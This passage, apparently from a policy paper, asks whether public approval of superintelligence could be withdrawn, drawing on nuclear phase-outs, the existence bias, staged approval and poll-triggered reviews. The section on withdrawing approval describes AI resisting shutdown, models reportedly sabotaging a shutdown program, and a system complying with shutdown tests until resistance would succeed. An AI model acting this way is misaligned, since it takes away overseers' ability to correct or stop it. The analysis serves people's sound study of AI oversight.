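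An accident can change the law within months, but when support recovers, the law usually takes years to follow. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany reversed its policy in less than four months. The Swiss government decided to give up nuclear power two months after the accident, but the ban on new plants took effect only in 2018, according to World Nuclear News. In the 2000s, most Swedes already wanted to keep their remaining reactors running, but parliament didn't abandon the phase-out until 2010. A majority of Germans opposed the reactor closures in 2023, and the law still hasn't changed.

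An accident makes nuclear power an urgent issue for politicians, but a gradual recovery in support gives them no reason to act in any particular month. Reversing the law can also mean breaking up a coalition or fighting a referendum. Italy's parliament acted sooner than most, when SWG's poll found more supporters than opponents but no majority of all adults.

The time it takes to close and build plants adds a second delay. The first Swedish reactor to close because of the 1980 referendum shut 19 years later, and the last German one closed almost 12 years after the 2011 vote. Building new plants takes longer still. Italy's energy minister suggests that the first ones could open in 2033 or 2034, some 46 years after the referendum that closed the old ones. Switzerland's energy minister, Albert Rösti, told reporters in 2024 that his country would have to start immediately to be ready for a need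 that might arise "in the next 15 years" (Fortune, 2024).

Because of these two delays, a country's energy policy can reflect what the public wanted ten or more years earlier. Germans who voted for the parties behind the 2011 nuclear phase-out law saw it completed in 2023, when most Germans no longer wanted the closures.

A slow phase-out is also easier to reverse. Sweden phased out nuclear power so slowly that six reactors were still running when the public changed its mind. Italy closed all its reactors within three years, so Italians who now want nuclear power have to start again.

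### Why support after approval is weak evidence of consent

People tend to favour whatever already exists, so support for a technology may rise after the government approves it even if people learn nothing good about it. If national support rose from 52% just before approval to 60% two years later, the government would naturally claim that experience had won people over, but this tendency might explain some of the increase.

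Psychologists call this the existence bias. In experiments published in 2009, Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall found that people judged an arrangement more favourably when they believed it was the current one than when they saw it as an alternative. In a related study, people thought better of acupuncture when they were told it had existed for longer. Crandall and colleagues also asked a representative sample of Americans about torturing suspected terrorists. Half read that the practice was new, and half read that American forces had used it for more than 40 years. The second group supported it more and considered it more justified.

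These experiments measured immediate reactions to a sentence or two, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be after years of public argument. Field studies come closer to those conditions. The psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed people in San Francisco shortly before and after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect. They were less opposed to the ban once it was in force, though it had had little time to affect them. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin found that smokers there remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban. They seem to have played down what they had lost.

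Ireland's ban on smoking in workplaces, which began in March 2004, produced a much larger change. Researchers surveyed the same smokers before and after the ban, and the share who supported a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% within about a year. Part of this may be the same kind of adjustment, but smokers had also learned that pubs were pleasant without smoke and that standing outside was bearable. Support should count as consent if people changed their minds because they saw how the law works, but not if they have only come to accept something they can't change. A poll that only measures support for the law can't distinguish between these cases.

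Opinion doesn't always move towards a new law, either. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, because when government spending on something rises, Americans tend to want less of an increase the following year. The nuclear phase-outs fit this pattern better than they fit the existence bias, since support for new reactors grew after the Swiss and Swedish bans had been law for years.

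It isn't always clear what people regard as the status quo. In Germany in April 2023, the phase-out was the law but the reactors were still running, so the existence bias could have pulled opinion either way.

Decisions can also change what people think others believe. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Participants came to think that more Americans supported it, but their own attitudes did not change. If opponents then keep quiet because they believe they are in the minority, support may look firmer than it is.

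Approval also changes the question pollsters ask. In the 2026 Swiss poll, 79% wanted to keep existing nuclear plants running as long as they were safe, but only 50% supported allowing new ones. A poll on superintelligence would resemble the question about new plants before approval and the question about existing plants afterwards. The 29-point gap between those two questions is larger than most real changes in nuclear opinion.

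The same bias would work against superintelligence while a prohibition was in force. Some people might oppose lifting the prohibition simply because it was already in place. After approval, a majority that turns against a technology already in use has probably done so despite the bias, which makes it stronger evidence of public opinion than an equally large majority in favour.

### Whether anyone could withdraw approval of superintelligence

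Germany could take 12 years to close its nuclear reactors because a reactor stays in place and stops when its operators shut it down. The public's change of mind eventually took effect, even if many people had changed their minds again by then.

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might not be like this. Developers train an AI through an automated process, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't fully inspect the results, so the AI may end up with goals that nobody chose. Current systems already misbehave in ways their developers tried to prevent. An AI with unwanted goals would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve them afterwards. Less capable systems would probably fail to prevent a shutdown, but a system better than humans at every relevant skill might succeed. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest of these problems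 may appear only once AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

There is some early evidence that an AI might resist being switched off. In 2025, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a program meant to shut them down during a task, occasionally even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. The models may have just been trying to finish the task, and they posed no danger in that test. But an AI could resist a shutdown for that reason alone, even if it didn't value its own survival, because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal.

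FLI's other condition, a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed controllably, is meant to rule this out. If the scientists are right, people should be able to switch it off, so reversing the decision would be technically possible. But if they are wrong, the public may be unable to reverse its decision when it would most want to.

Even a system that obeyed every instruction could be hard to withdraw. Hospitals and power grids might depend on it within a few years. Someone could copy the trained model and run it in another country. By definition, a superintelligence would also be better than any human at persuasion, so a majority in favour might exist partly because the system had persuaded people. An obedient system would have no motive of its own to campaign, but the company that owned it would have a motive to use it for that purpose.

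### Approving superintelligence in stages

One reply is that governments could approve superintelligence in stages. They could first allow more capable AI in a few sealed research sites, then limited use, and then general use. Each stage would require renewed public support and would have to be reversible in practice.

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for a prohibition, but it contains a possible mechanism for responding to a loss of public support. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Its members could change both limits later. They could raise the upper limit tenfold at a time, ask the public again before each increase, and lower it if support disappeared. But the computing needed for a given level of ability falls every year, so AI could still become more capable under an unchanged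 limit, without any vote.

New Swiss nuclear plants would face something close to staged approval. In SCNAT's *Checking in with… Jochen Markard*, the energy researcher identifies seven critical points before one could operate. They include the coming referendum, a law on subsidies, the framework licence and the building permit, and several could lead to further popular votes. He warns that a "no" at just one key decision could stop the whole process. If each of seven stages had an 80% chance of passing, and the results were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be

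$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21.$$

A public that approved one stage would probably approve the next, so the chance of passing every stage would be higher than if the votes were independent. Staging still makes final approval less likely than a single vote would, and someone worried about an irreversible mistake may welcome that.

Approval in stages would also give people results to judge, as the first IVF babies did. But a good record at one stage is limited evidence about the next if the most serious problems appear only in more capable systems. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate AI research could set off rapid and uncontrollable gains in capability. A project approved for one stage might then reach the next before anyone had voted on that stage.

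The existence bias is also a problem because each stage makes the technology more familiar and makes the next stage a small extension of what already exists. A public that would have refused general use at first might accept it after four stages without ever seeing strong evidence for it.

Stockholm found a way to reduce this problem when it introduced a charge for driving into the city. Most residents opposed the charge before a trial began in January 2006. The trial and its charges ended as planned on 31 July, and that September the city narrowly voted in favour of the charge. By then, residents had lived with the charge and then without it again. A government could similarly switch off an advanced AI at the end of each stage and hold the vote while it was off. This would show the public what it would lose and test whether the system could be switched off.

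A shutdown test also has limits, because a system that expected to be switched on again, or was waiting for a better opportunity, might comply every time until it reached a stage where resistance would work. So staged approval makes the early decisions reversible but not the last one, and people may not be able to tell in advance which stage is the last.

### Expiry dates, reviews and polls that trigger them

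Reversible approval also needs a rule for when to reconsider it. An expiry date ends approval unless the public or parliament renews it. A scheduled review also has a fixed date, but approval continues unless a vote ends it. A poll-triggered review happens whenever measured support falls below a set level.

If a technology starts with 58% support, an accident could cut support to 45% and keep it below half for eight months before it recovers. Or support could fall by 2 points a year with no recovery and drop below half after four years.

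| | Brief break | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after five years | Ends approval only if the renewal date falls within the eight months | Ends approval one year after the majority is lost |
| Scheduled review after five years | Same timing, but a government can wait for support to recover | Same timing, but a government can do nothing |
| Review after any quarterly poll below 50% | Almost always triggers a review | Triggers a review promptly, or too early because of sampling error |
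| Review when a year's polls average below 50% | Usually triggers no review | Triggers a review about six months after the majority is lost |

If an eight-month break is equally likely to come at any time in the five years, a fixed date has about a 13% chance of falling within it. Fixed dates handle slow erosion reasonably well in this example, but partly by luck. If support fell by 1.5 points a year instead, it would still be at 50.5% after five years, and approval would continue. By the next date, support would be down to 43%, and the technology would have lacked a majority for more than four and a half years.

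A single poll below 50% is too sensitive a trigger for a review. If true support stayed at 52%, four polls of 1,000 people a year would cause at least one unnecessary review in about a third of years. Averaging the year's four polls would prevent most of these reviews. In the accident example, quarterly readings of 58%, 45%, 49%, 54% and 57% would never bring the yearly average below 50%.

An expiry date can have little effect if nobody can act on it, as in Italy. According to a country profile by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Italy's five-year moratorium on nuclear power expired in December 1993, but the government kept excluding nuclear energy, and by then the country had no working plants. Superintelligence would pose the opposite problem, because the system would still be running when approval expired and somebody would have to switch it off. Governments might also renew approval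 out of habit, as the Swiss parliament has done with its moratorium on GM crops.

A petition is another possible trigger, but in Switzerland a small minority can use one to force a vote. The 131,800 signatures against new reactors came from about 2% of voters. A petition is therefore good evidence of how strongly opponents feel, but it doesn't reliably show whether the majority has gone.

For superintelligence, the yearly average could react too slowly, because it is designed to ignore brief losses of the majority and an accident might be the only warning the public gets. In its response in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months before parliament decided their future. A rule for AI could likewise suspend a system immediately after a serious incident or one very bad poll, and end approval only if support stayed low for a year. A mistaken suspension would lose a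 few months of use, but after a year of waiting for the average to fall, it could be too late to stop the system.
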